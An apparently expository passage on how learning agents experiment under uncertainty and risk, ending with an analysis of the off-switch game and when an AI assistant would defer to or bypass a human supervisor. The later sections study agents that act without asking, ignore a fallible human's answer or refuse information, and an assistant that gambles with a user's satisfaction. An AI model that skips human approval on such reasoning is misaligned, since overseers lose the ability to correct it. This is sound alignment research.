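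With v = 4, the best first action is 1.33 at m = 1 and 3.03 at m = 3. The excess over the myopic action falls from 0.87 to 0.33 and then to 0.03, because an agent that already has good reason to take a large action learns from it anyway. The same pattern appears over an infinite horizon. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, computed the best policy numerically for an agent that discounts costs by half each period. This policy differs noticeably from acting on the current estimate only where the estimate is close to zero and its variance is large.

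### When doing less teaches more

Economists took up experimentation soon after the engineers. In 1972, Edward Prescott analysed the problem of an input with an unknown effect. Grossman, Kihlstrom and Mirman (1977) developed a theory of learning by doing, in which people and firms learn about a product or a market by using it. For example, a consumer who is unsure how well a drug works may take more of it than she otherwise would, because a larger dose has a clearer effect.

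An agent can experiment by doing less as well as by doing more. *Monopoly Experimentation* (Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano, 1993) examines when a monopolist that is unsure of demand should depart from its myopic output, and whether it should produce more or less. The principle, as Koulovatianos and colleagues put it, is to "spread apart the distributions from which the prices are drawn".

Suppose a monopolist without costs sells Q units, and the average price is either 10 − Q or 10 − 2Q, with equal probability. The gap between the two prices is Q, so selling more makes them easier to tell apart. If the second curve is 16 − 2Q instead, the two curves cross at Q = 6. The myopic output, which maximizes expected immediate profit, is then 4.33. Below the crossing, the gap is 6 − Q and grows as the monopolist sells less, so probing lowers output.

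If the second curve is 14 − 2Q, the myopic output is 4, where the curves cross. The average price there is 6 on both curves, so the monopolist learns nothing from its sales about which curve it faces. If it is myopic, it will sell 4 units forever and earn 24 a period on average. If it knew the curve, it would sell 5 units on the first and earn 25, or sell 3.5 on the second and earn 24.5. Economists call an action like this confounding, because the outcome looks the same whichever possibility is true.

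Good performance can also destroy information. Kjellqvist (2024) studies a controller that tries to keep a number near zero but measures only its size, not its sign. The controller becomes less certain of the sign as the number gets closer to zero, and loses track of the sign altogether if the number reaches zero.

An assistant faces a similar conflict if it learns mainly from emails that the user writes herself. The more it writes for her, the fewer of her own choices it sees. In the two-period model, suppose the feedback is θ plus noise with variance 1 + a², so that larger actions make the feedback noisier. The equation for the first action still holds with the new p(a), but p′(a) is now positive when a is positive, so the probing term lowers the action. With the other parameters at 1, probing lowers the first action from 1 to 0.89 at β = 0. At β = 1, probing lowers it from 0.33 to 0.30,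 so hedging and probing now both reduce it. At β = −0.2, hedging raises the first action, while probing lowers it from 1.67 to 1.54.

### Investors who affect their own evidence

Learning in finance is not always passive. An investor may get to see a private company's detailed accounts only after buying a stake. A fund large enough to move prices can also affect what it learns. If an order of size a raises the price by λa plus zero-mean noise, and the fund doesn't know λ, it faces the active model with λ in place of θ. The fund has to trade to learn about λ from its own orders, so a small test order may be worth its cost.

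The fund may also want to learn the stock's average return μ. The price change combines μ, the effect of the fund's own order and ordinary noise. If the fund's uncertainty about λ has variance L, a trade of size a adds a²L to the variance of the noise in its evidence about μ. By trading more, the fund therefore learns more about its influence on the price and less about the stock. The hedging results still apply to a small investor in a listed stock, but they leave out the effect of a large fund's trades on what it learns.

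### How far agents can compute the right amount of probing

The two-period model is easy to solve because only the first action can produce useful evidence. With more periods, each action affects the evidence available for every later action, so the agent has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold. Wang and colleagues note that even with a single unknown number and normally distributed noise, the optimal policy generally has no closed form. *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) says that exact dual control is tractable only for relatively small problems and that practical methods are approximations.

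One approximation is to add a bonus to the agent's reward for informative actions. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) uses such bonuses to keep the computation simple for linear systems with quadratic costs. In the risk-neutral two-period model, the correct bonus is (v − p(a))/(2c), the variance that the first action removes divided by 2c. A myopic agent that received this bonus on top of its ordinary reward would choose the right first action. Over longer horizons, designers have to estimate the bonus, and if it is too large, the agent experiments more than is good for the user.

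Rantzer instead derives an explicit policy that protects against the worst case, without assigning probabilities to the unknown parameters. The controller acts on its estimate once it has enough data and randomises its input when the data are insufficient. In one simulation of an unstable system, it did nothing for the first three steps because exploring wasn't yet worthwhile, then randomised its input at the fourth and quickly learned the parameters. An inactive agent may therefore be postponing an experiment rather than overlooking it.

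How much an agent loses by never probing depends on how informative its ordinary actions are. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares a controller that ignores feedback, one that acts on its estimate, and an optimal one. In some conditions, feedback brings only a bounded advantage. In others, acting on the estimate is enough for the advantage to grow linearly. In a third set of conditions, the controller must probe to get that linear growth.

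## Does a more risk-averse agent experiment less?

In the two-period model with active evidence, a more risk-averse agent takes a smaller first action and therefore learns less. In other problems, a more risk-averse agent may be more willing to try something unknown. The simplest is the two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between an option it knows (the safe arm) and one it doesn't (the risky arm), and learns about the risky arm only by choosing it.

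*Risk aversion in expected intertemporal discounted utilities bandit problems* (Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma, 2009) shows that an agent with a more concave utility function is more likely to choose the safe arm, as most people would expect. *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion* (Novák and Willems, 2018) shows that a more risk-averse agent can instead be less likely to choose it.

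### The cutoff for trying the risky arm

In Novák and Willems's model, time is continuous and the agent discounts the future at rate r. The safe arm pays s once per unit of time on average. The risky arm is either good, paying h at random moments λ times per unit of time on average, or bad, never paying. The agent assigns probability p to the risky arm being good. A single payoff proves that it is good, and p falls until one arrives. The agent applies its utility function u, with u(0) = 0, to each payoff separately and adds up the discounted results. A good risky arm is better than the safe one, so λu(h) is greater than u(s).

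The agent should try the risky arm whenever p is above a cutoff p*. At the cutoff, it is indifferent between taking the safe arm and trying the risky one for another moment. The safe arm gives it u(s) per unit of time, and the risky arm gives it pλu(h) on average. The risky arm may also prove to be good, which happens at rate pλ. The agent then earns λu(h) instead of u(s) forever, a gain worth (λu(h) − u(s))/r. If nothing arrives, it goes back to the safe arm. Therefore

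u(s) = p*λu(h) + p*λ(λu(h) − u(s))/r,

and solving for p* gives Novák and Willems's formula:

p* = (r/λ)u(s)/[(r/λ + 1)(λu(h) − u(s)) + (r/λ)u(s)].

A myopic agent ignores the last term of the first equation, which is the value of the information, so its cutoff is u(s)/(λu(h)).

The table compares a risk-neutral agent, with u(x) = x, and a risk-averse one, with u(x) = √x. The safe payoff s is 1 throughout. The discount rate is 1 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the last two.

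| A good risky arm pays | Utility | Myopic cutoff | Optimal cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, four times per unit of time | x | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, four times per unit of time | √x | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 9, once every two units of time | x | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 9, once every two units of time | √x | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When the payoffs are small and frequent, the risk-averse agent perseveres for longer. Suppose both agents start at p = 0.5 and no payoff arrives. The risk-neutral agent gives up after 0.40 units of time and the risk-averse agent after 0.55. If the arm is good, the probability of abandoning it is 20 percent for the risk-neutral agent and 11 percent for the risk-averse agent. When the payoffs are large and rare, the risk-neutral agent gives up after 3.9 units of time, while the risk-averse agent is already at its cutoff and has no reason to start.

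Novák and Willems prove that the more risk-averse agent has the higher cutoff if h is greater than s, the lower cutoff if h is less than s, and the same cutoff if h equals s. They explain that the earlier theorem of Chancelier and colleagues covers only the first case. If every choice brings a single payoff of either h or nothing, that is the only interesting case, because a risky arm that never pays more than s is not worth trying. The more risk-averse agent can have the lower cutoff only if a good risky arm pays more often than the safe one.

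The order of the cutoffs is the same for a team of N agents that share what they learn, such as copies of one assistant. Each payoff informs all of them, so the value of the information is N times as large and every cutoff falls. With ten agents and small, frequent payoffs, the cutoffs are 2.4 percent without risk aversion and 1.3 percent with it.

### Frequent payoffs or information?

Novák and Willems offer two reasons for the reversal. First, trying the risky arm produces information that reduces the agent's later risk, and a risk-averse agent values this more. Second, a risk-averse agent prefers frequent small payoffs to rare large ones. The abstract of the journal version, *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (2018), which they wrote with Godfrey Keller, mentions only the first.

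Their own algebra favours the second. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by u(s) leaves

p* = (r/λ)/[(1 + r/λ)g − 1], where g = λu(h)/u(s).

g measures how much better a good risky arm is than the safe one, and the myopic cutoff is 1/g. The utility function affects the myopic and optimal cutoffs only through g, and both fall as g rises, so the agent with the lower myopic cutoff always has the lower optimal cutoff too. The reversal therefore appears even in myopic agents, which place no value on information. In the table, the myopic cutoffs for small, frequent payoffs are 0.50 and 0.35.

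The case in which h equals s supports the same conclusion, because the two cutoffs are then equal for every λ. If information made the risky arm especially attractive to risk-averse agents, they should have the lower cutoff, at least when λ is high and agents soon recognize a good arm. A high λ lowers every agent's cutoff, and it matters for the reversal because small payoffs have to be frequent to be worth pursuing.

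The agent in this model also does not dislike doubt about the arm. Its expected utility is proportional to p, so over the next moment a doubtful arm is as attractive as one known to pay at the rate pλ. Information about the arm helps the agent only by letting it choose better later. The risk-averse agent in the first example values this information more, but only because it values a good arm more.

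Experimenting can also mean choosing the risky arm when the safe one would be better today. The agent does this when p lies between its optimal and myopic cutoffs. With small, frequent payoffs, that range is 0.33 wide for the risk-neutral agent and 0.25 wide for the risk-averse one. With large, rare payoffs, the widths are 0.10 and 0.17. By this measure, the risk-averse agent experiments less when payoffs are small and frequent, even though it is more willing to choose the risky arm in that example, and more when they are large and rare.

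Novák and Willems warn against inferring people's risk attitudes from choices they make while learning. They suggest that the reversal might explain why studies disagree on whether risk-averse people are less likely to start a business. That seems doubtful, because the reversal would require a successful business to pay smaller amounts more often than a salary does. Their other example, software that learns which advertisements to show, fits the model better because clicks are small, frequent rewards.

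### When evidence costs money

An agent may also be able to buy evidence before it commits. In *Risk Aversion, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption*, Smith and Ulu (2017) study a buyer who can adopt a new technology, reject it, or pay for another signal about its value and decide later. They prove that if one buyer should reject the technology, any more risk-averse buyer with the same beliefs should reject it too. Rejecting leaves both with the same certain wealth, while adopting and waiting are gambles, which are worth less to the more risk-averse buyer.

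In their numerical example, the technology is worth between −0.5 and 0.5, each signal costs 0.01, and the buyer starts with wealth of 1.06 and a slightly favourable belief. In one sequence of signals, a risk-neutral buyer pays for six signals, four of them negative, before rejecting the technology. A buyer with a relative risk aversion of 6 rejects it after the first negative signal.

Risk aversion has no consistent effect on the choice between adopting now and waiting. Suppose a buyer has 100 dollars, and a technology will bring her another 100 with probability 0.9 or cost her 95 with probability 0.1. For 4.90 dollars she can buy a test that detects half of the bad cases and never raises a false alarm. A risk-neutral buyer adopts without testing, because the test costs slightly more than it saves on average. A buyer with relative risk aversion R = ½ pays for the test, but a buyer with R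 = 1 (logarithmic utility) again adopts without it. If she paid for the test and it missed a bad case, she would be left with 10 cents instead of 5 dollars, and with logarithmic utility this outweighs the benefit of a lower chance of loss.

Smith and Ulu find that the same can happen without extreme risk aversion, because paying for information makes the worst outcomes less likely but also worse. They cite Hilton's 1981 result that the value of information doesn't consistently rise or fall with risk aversion. They prove that, under a standard condition on the signals, a risk-neutral buyer should adopt whenever a buyer with exponential utility should. This result doesn't extend to two buyers who both have exponential utility but differ in risk aversion.

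### Three places where risk attitude can enter

Novák and Willems's agent applies its utility function to each payoff separately. With square-root utility, one payoff of 1 counts as 1, but four payoffs of 0.25 count as 2, even if they arrive within the same hour. Recording an assistant's benefit to the user in smaller portions would therefore change how the assistant behaves. The exponential utility in the two-period model avoids this because it applies to the total reward.

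Risk attitude can also apply to the agent's posterior, the probabilities it assigns to different models of the world. Such a risk-averse agent calculates the expected reward under each model and is averse only to uncertainty about which model is true.

A small example separates these attitudes. An agent can have 1 unit per period for certain, or one of four alternatives:

- A: a fair coin toss that pays 3 or nothing, offered for a single period;
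- B: a new toss of the same kind in each of 100 periods;
- C: an option that is equally likely to pay 3 in all 100 periods or nothing in any of them, with no way back;
- D: the same option as C, except that the agent can return to the certain payment after the first period.

A risk-neutral agent accepts all four. The table shows what three risk-averse agents do. Two use square-root utility, and the third averages its expected reward over the worst quarter of its posterior.

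| Risk aversion applies to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each payoff | declines | declines | declines | accepts |
| Total reward | declines | accepts | declines | accepts |
| The posterior over models | accepts | accepts | declines | declines |

An agent that is risk-averse about its total accepts B because luck largely evens out over 100 tosses. It declines C because the same unknown determines the outcome in every period. An agent that is risk-averse about each payoff treats B and C the same.

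Only D involves learning. An agent that tries it loses 1 unit if it turns out badly and gains 200 if it turns out well. The agent that is risk-averse about models still declines, because it averages over only the worst quarter of its posterior, where D is always bad and trying it leaves 99 units instead of 100. If it averaged over slightly more than the worst half, it would accept. It is therefore hard to predict how much a risk-averse agent will experiment without knowing what it is averse to.

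### Pessimism about models

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply risk aversion to the posterior in a general learning problem. Their agent doesn't know how its actions change the state of the world. For each action, it calculates the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows under every model θ. It ranks the actions by the conditional value-at-risk of these totals over its posterior. At a risk level α of 0.9, this is the average over the worst tenth of the posterior, and at α = 0 it is the ordinary average.

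Their main theorem measures how pessimistic this makes the agent. For a fixed policy and a large number N of observations, the agent underestimates the value of each step by about

γσc(α)/√N,

where γ is the discount factor and σ measures how much the value of the next state varies. The underestimates then accumulate over future steps. The factor c(α) is 0.80 if the agent averages over the worst half of its posterior, 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.67 for the worst hundredth. An agent that considers only the worst hundredth therefore needs about eleven times as much data to be as close to the truth as one that considers the worst half. For any α below 1, the pessimism disappears as the data accumulate.

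σ is larger for states that supply a smaller share of the data, so less familiar situations look worse to this agent. Probing has the opposite effect, because an agent that looks ahead has more to learn from what it has rarely tried. Wang and Zhou note that many earlier methods made the agent act at random some of the time to ensure that it explored. This can lead to regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy, that grows in proportion to time.

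Their agent instead draws a limited number of models from its posterior and chooses the policy that is best by its risk measure for that sample. Sometimes the sample happens to make an unfamiliar action look good, so the agent tries it. The agent draws more models when α is higher. Wang and Zhou prove that its regret grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step tends to zero. For simpler problems, in which actions don't affect future states, they prove the same for regret measured by the agent's own risk-averse standard.

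The agent explores, but it doesn't anticipate learning. It plans as if its current posterior will stay fixed, and applies the risk measure to a newly drawn model at every future step. It therefore has no hedging demand in the investor's sense and doesn't experiment on purpose. Because it draws a new model at each step, it also doesn't account for the same error repeating in every period, which is what makes the learning investor cautious.

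### A limited budget

An agent that only adds up its rewards can still act as if it were risk-averse or risk-seeking. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give an agent a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the agent must stop if the budget reaches zero. It can't lose more than it has, so a loss of 100 takes only 10 from an agent with a budget of 10. The agent knows all the probabilities, so it has nothing to learn. It still fails the third condition for a myopic policy, because today's action can end its chance to act later.

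In one of their examples, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. Asking for more detail adds 1 for certain. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so its own averages become 1 for asking, 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the very detailed one. It therefore gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user, who bears the whole loss.

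Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it tends to gamble near the end, because it has few future rewards to lose and somebody else bears part of any loss. If the budget is small but many rounds remain, it tends to prefer safety, because it would lose all its later rewards if the budget ran out.

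Another example shows the effect of the number of rounds in a game with two coins. A silver coin always pays 1 dollar, and a gold coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability. The player starts with 1 dollar. In a three-round game, the average final budget is 6.88 dollars if the player chooses gold first and 6.50 dollars if the player chooses silver first. In a ten-round game, the averages are 10 dollars for gold first and 11 dollars for silver first.

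Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on both games. The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver in both. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models chose silver in the short game too. The researchers intended the test only as an illustration and did not try to establish statistical significance.

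Larger penalties may not correct the gambling. With a budget of 10, changing the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 doesn't affect the assistant's choice, because it loses only 10 either way. The designers have to make a different action more attractive. Here they could get the assistant to ask for more detail by raising the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee success with this approach only if some alternative action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one.

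### Caution from the prior

An agent's beliefs about what is possible can also make it cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward, so it is risk-neutral. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. In familiar situations, a long record of good rewards makes −L seem very unlikely. In a new situation, that record is weaker evidence, and the agent could lose far more than it could gain.

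The agent hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or AI policy, whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 has value 1, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. It therefore hands over control if q is at least 2/(L + 1), which is 2 percent for L = 99 and 0.2 percent for L = 999.

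This agent leaves exploration to a mentor, who takes over at random times. At step t, the mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The number of steps, out of the first T, at which it does noticeably worse grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any ε > 0.

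The share of time under a mentor's control also tends to zero, but slowly because of the schedule. With γ = 0.99, random exploration alone puts a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps, and about 26 percent after a billion. The number of handovers caused by low expected value has a limit however long the agent runs, but that limit grows in proportion to L.

The safety guarantee covers events that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the agent will never cause the event on its own initiative before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit needed to recognise a catastrophe doubles the L required. The theorem doesn't protect against an event once a mentor has caused it.

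Ebtekar and Cohen's agent considers every computable environment, so no computer can run it exactly. They acknowledge that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Since it treats harmful and beneficial novelty alike, it may avoid a useful result that none of its mentors could achieve. More capable or adventurous mentors would allow it to do more, but its safety would depend on how safe those mentors are.

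## Will the agent ask the human, or avoid finding out?

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor when its prospects look bad. An agent can also ask about a single action before taking it. If asking takes no time or effort, a risk-neutral agent seems to have good reason to ask, because the answer may reveal that its best guess is wrong. A theorem of decision theory supports this, but real agents and humans may not meet its conditions.

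### Why free evidence cannot hurt

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Let E[f] be the expected utility of an act f under the agent's current beliefs, and let f* be the act that is best now. Before choosing, the agent will learn which one of several possibilities e is true. Whatever it learns, f* will still be available, so

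max E[f | e] ≥ E[f* | e],

where the maximum is over all the acts. Multiply both sides by the probability of e and add up over every e. The right-hand side becomes E[f*], because the average of the agent's later expectations is its present expectation. The left-hand side becomes the expected utility of learning first. Learning first is therefore at least as good as deciding now, and strictly better if some possible e would make another act better than f*.

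Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. If it can choose the best tax regime for each state, it will do at least as well as it would with the best single regime for the whole country.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best act. The evidence must also be free, in the broad sense that gathering it doesn't change the available acts, their utilities or the facts on which their success depends. A question that changes what the human wants would break this condition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) also mentions Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that people who acquire information can end up worse off because of how others respond.

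A further assumption is that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow question this with the example of an unmarked clock. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a smaller version, in which the hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a quick glance rules out only the opposite position. The agent can bet on odd or even, winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong. Without looking, it declines both bets. If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves 1, 2 and 4, so the agent bets on even and loses. It would also lose at the other three positions, so it should not look. The example works only if the agent can't tell which positions the glance has ruled out, since otherwise it could work out where the hand is. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like this.

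### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to a robot that a human can switch off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or defer by proposing the action and letting her approve or reject it. A rational human approves if U is at least zero.

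Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, later illustrated the game with an assistant, Rob, who may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

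Let B be the action's average benefit, counting bad cases as zero, and H its average harm, counting good cases as zero. For this hotel, B is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and H is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Acting is worth B − H, doing nothing is worth zero, and deferring to a rational human is worth B. The gain from deferring is therefore H if the robot would otherwise act and B if it would otherwise do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

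Rob gains from asking because Alice's answer depends on U, not because of risk aversion. If lightning were as likely as Alice to switch Rob off, waiting for it would never be better than the best of Rob's other options.

The gain from deferring grows with the robot's uncertainty. If its belief about U is normal with mean 1, the gain is 0.08 when the variance is 1 and 0.40 when it is 4. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

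### How many mistakes will the agent tolerate?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives several reasons why an agent, Rob, might not defer to a human, Alice. The simplest is that Alice's answer may be misleading. She may be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob may hear "no" over a noisy line when she said "yes".

Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability q, whatever the value of U. Deferring then brings the benefit of a good action with probability 1 − q and the harm of a bad one with probability q, so it is worth (1 − q)B − qH. Subtracting B − H, the value of acting, leaves

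H − q(B + H).

A risk-neutral agent that would otherwise act should therefore defer if q is below H/(B + H). For Russell's hotel the limit is 8/26, or 31 percent.

Neth also considers a more promising hotel, with a value anywhere from −10 to 90. Here B is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and H is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Booking outright is worth 40, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. The limit on her error rate falls to 0.5/41, or 1.2 percent. An agent that is confident enough will act without asking, however small the error rate.

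This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers learns the answer but also gives up the choice. With q at 2 percent, Rob values deferring at 39.7. He would value hearing Alice's answer and still deciding for himself at 40, because he would book regardless of her answer. Neth calls an incentive to listen and then ignore the answer "cold comfort".

The two kinds of mistake don't matter equally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human to err more often about good actions than about bad ones, or the reverse. They represent an irrational human as one who maximises her true utility with some probability and minimises it otherwise. The value of deferring is then

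P(good) × P(she is right if it is good) × average good value + P(bad) × P(she is wrong if it is bad) × average bad value.

The printed theorem has the probability that Alice is right in the last term, but the proof gives the correct version. If Alice sometimes approves bad hotels but never rejects good ones, Rob loses nothing by asking. If she never approves bad hotels but rejects more than 1.2 percent of good ones, he should book the promising one without asking. A confident agent bypasses the human mainly because it expects her to reject good options.

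The effect of human error also depends on when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, approving an option worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/b)), where a larger b means noisier choices. For the promising hotel, deferring is better than booking until b reaches about 6.6. At that point Alice answers wrongly nearly 8 percent of the time, over six times the limit for mistakes that are equally likely whatever the stakes. She is wrong about a third of the time for a hotel worth −5, but only about once in 900 times for one worth 45.

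The agent's beliefs about rare disasters matter even more. Suppose Rob gives a 1 percent probability to the booking being worth −1,000 and otherwise has the same belief about the promising hotel. H rises to 10.5, B falls slightly to 40.1, and the limit rises from 1.2 to 21 percent. An agent that takes catastrophe seriously will tolerate a very unreliable supervisor. Neth would reply that designers then have to give the agent the right prior, which may be as hard as giving it the right reward function. Uncertainty about the reward was supposed to make the agent safe even if its designers got the details wrong. Neth describes an agent so sure of its plan to stop climate change that it permanently turns the sky orange without asking.

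However, some disobedience is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues, who found that an agent serving an imperfectly rational person can do better by acting on her inferred preferences than by obeying her literally. Such an agent has to judge when she is wrong, and its judgement depends on the same prior.

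### Agents that would rather not know

Neth also objects that the agent may follow a decision theory in which free information can have negative value, or may doubt that it will update correctly.

The best-known theory of the first kind is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. Order the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. Start with the worst, and add each improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much:

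u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the i-th. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 2.5, because a probability of ½ counts as only ¼. The agent may value each extra unit equally and still be cautious, since r gives extra weight to the worse outcomes.

Ye gives an example in which an agent with r(p) = p² refuses free evidence. It must choose between two lotteries:

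| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Lottery 1 is now worth (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.28, and lottery 2 is worth −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14, so the agent prefers lottery 1. The agent can take a free test to learn whether state 3 is the true one. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it is not, the chance of winning 4 in lottery 2 doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and its weight quadruples from 1/9 to 4/9. Lottery 1 is then worth 1.11 and lottery 2 is worth 1.22, so the agent would switch to lottery 2. Because the agent knows this beforehand, taking the test amounts to choosing lottery 2. It refuses the test because it currently ranks lottery 2 lower.

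Refusals like this also arise in theories other than Buchak's. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) cites Peter Wakker's 1988 proof that Good's result fails in every theory that violates the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in states where both give the same result. Both options give the same result in state 3 of Ye's example, but ruling that state out reverses the agent's preference.

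An agent with imprecise probabilities can refuse information too. Suppose Rob knows only that Alice's error rate is between 0 and 5 percent, and judges each option by its lowest expected value over that range. Booking the promising hotel without asking is worth 40 at any error rate. If he asked and Alice said no, he would not book, because she might be infallible and the hotel would then certainly be bad. But asking and following her answer is worth as little as 38.45, if her error rate is 5 percent. He therefore books without asking, even if he would be free to ignore her answer.

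The objection about updating is that the agent may do it wrongly, partly because the calculation is hard. Neth cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. An advanced agent may also realise that its hardware or software can fail. Neth argues that if there is any chance the agent will update wrongly, there is some decision in which it should refuse free information.

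### What happens if the human never errs?

An agent that follows one of these other decision theories still has no reason to avoid a perfectly reliable human. If Alice never errs, deferring yields the larger of U and zero, whatever U is. Booking and doing nothing never yield more and sometimes yield less. When one option does at least as well as another in every state, neither risk-weighted expected utility nor the rule of judging options by their lowest expected value ranks it lower, so both kinds of agent will defer.

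The result is the same if Alice's answer is only advice. After an infallible no, every remaining value of U is negative, so an agent with any attitude to risk will decide against booking. A risk-weighted agent can refuse to ask Alice only if she might be wrong. This fits Buchak's explanation in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that a risk-averse agent avoids evidence when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gains. In the off-switch game, risk-weighted preferences are an obstacle to deference only if signals can mislead, though Neth presents the two as separate obstacles. No published reply to Neth appears to make this point.

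Rob doesn't have to update on Alice's decision if it takes effect automatically. If he has to interpret her answer and carry it out himself, his mistakes have the same effect as hers. If Alice is infallible but Rob has a probability δ of doing the opposite of what she says, δ replaces q in the earlier formula. He would then book the promising hotel without asking if δ were above 1.2 percent. Designers can avoid this problem by making the off switch work without the agent's cooperation.

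### Curved utility and weighted probabilities

With a fallible human, the agent's attitude to risk affects how many mistakes it tolerates. Take the exponential utility −exp(−0.05U) and add 1, which changes no choice but gives doing nothing a utility of zero. B and H are now averages of utility gains and losses. For the promising hotel,

B = [90 − 20(1 − e^(−4.5))]/100 = 0.702

H = [20(e^(0.5) − 1) − 10]/100 = 0.030.

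The limit H/(B + H) is 4.1 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a risk-neutral agent. The limit is higher because concave utility gives less weight to the good hotel Alice loses when a rejection is wrong and more weight to the bad hotel she avoids when it is correct.

For the risk-weighted agent, the sum over outcomes becomes an integral, because the hotel's value can be any number in the range. The agent starts from the lowest value and adds up r(P(U > x)) over all higher values x. With r(p) = p², booking the promising hotel is worth −10 + 100/3 = 23.3. Deferring is worth

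24.3(1 − q)² − q + q²/30,

which falls below 23.3 when q passes 2.0 percent.

The table gives the highest error rate at which each agent defers if Alice's answer is binding, and what the agent does above that rate.

| Agent | Value from −40 to 60 | Value from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 31%, then books | 1.2%, then books |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.05 | 32%, then does nothing | 4.1%, then books |
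| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 26%, then does nothing | 2.0%, then books |

Compared with acting at once, deferring replaces some losses and some gains with zero. Concave utility gives more weight to the avoided losses than to the forgone gains, and so does any r that gets steeper as p rises, such as p². A cautious agent of either kind will therefore defer whenever a risk-neutral agent would rather defer than act.

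Caution can still make an agent defer less when its alternative is to do nothing, because a fallible human may approve something harmful. For Russell's hotel, the limit under exponential utility rises to 50 percent at a β of about 0.025, where the agent is indifferent between booking and doing nothing, then falls to 32 percent at β = 0.05 and 9 percent at β = 0.1. An agent that stops asking for this reason leaves Alice without a hotel, which is less worrying than booking one against her wishes.

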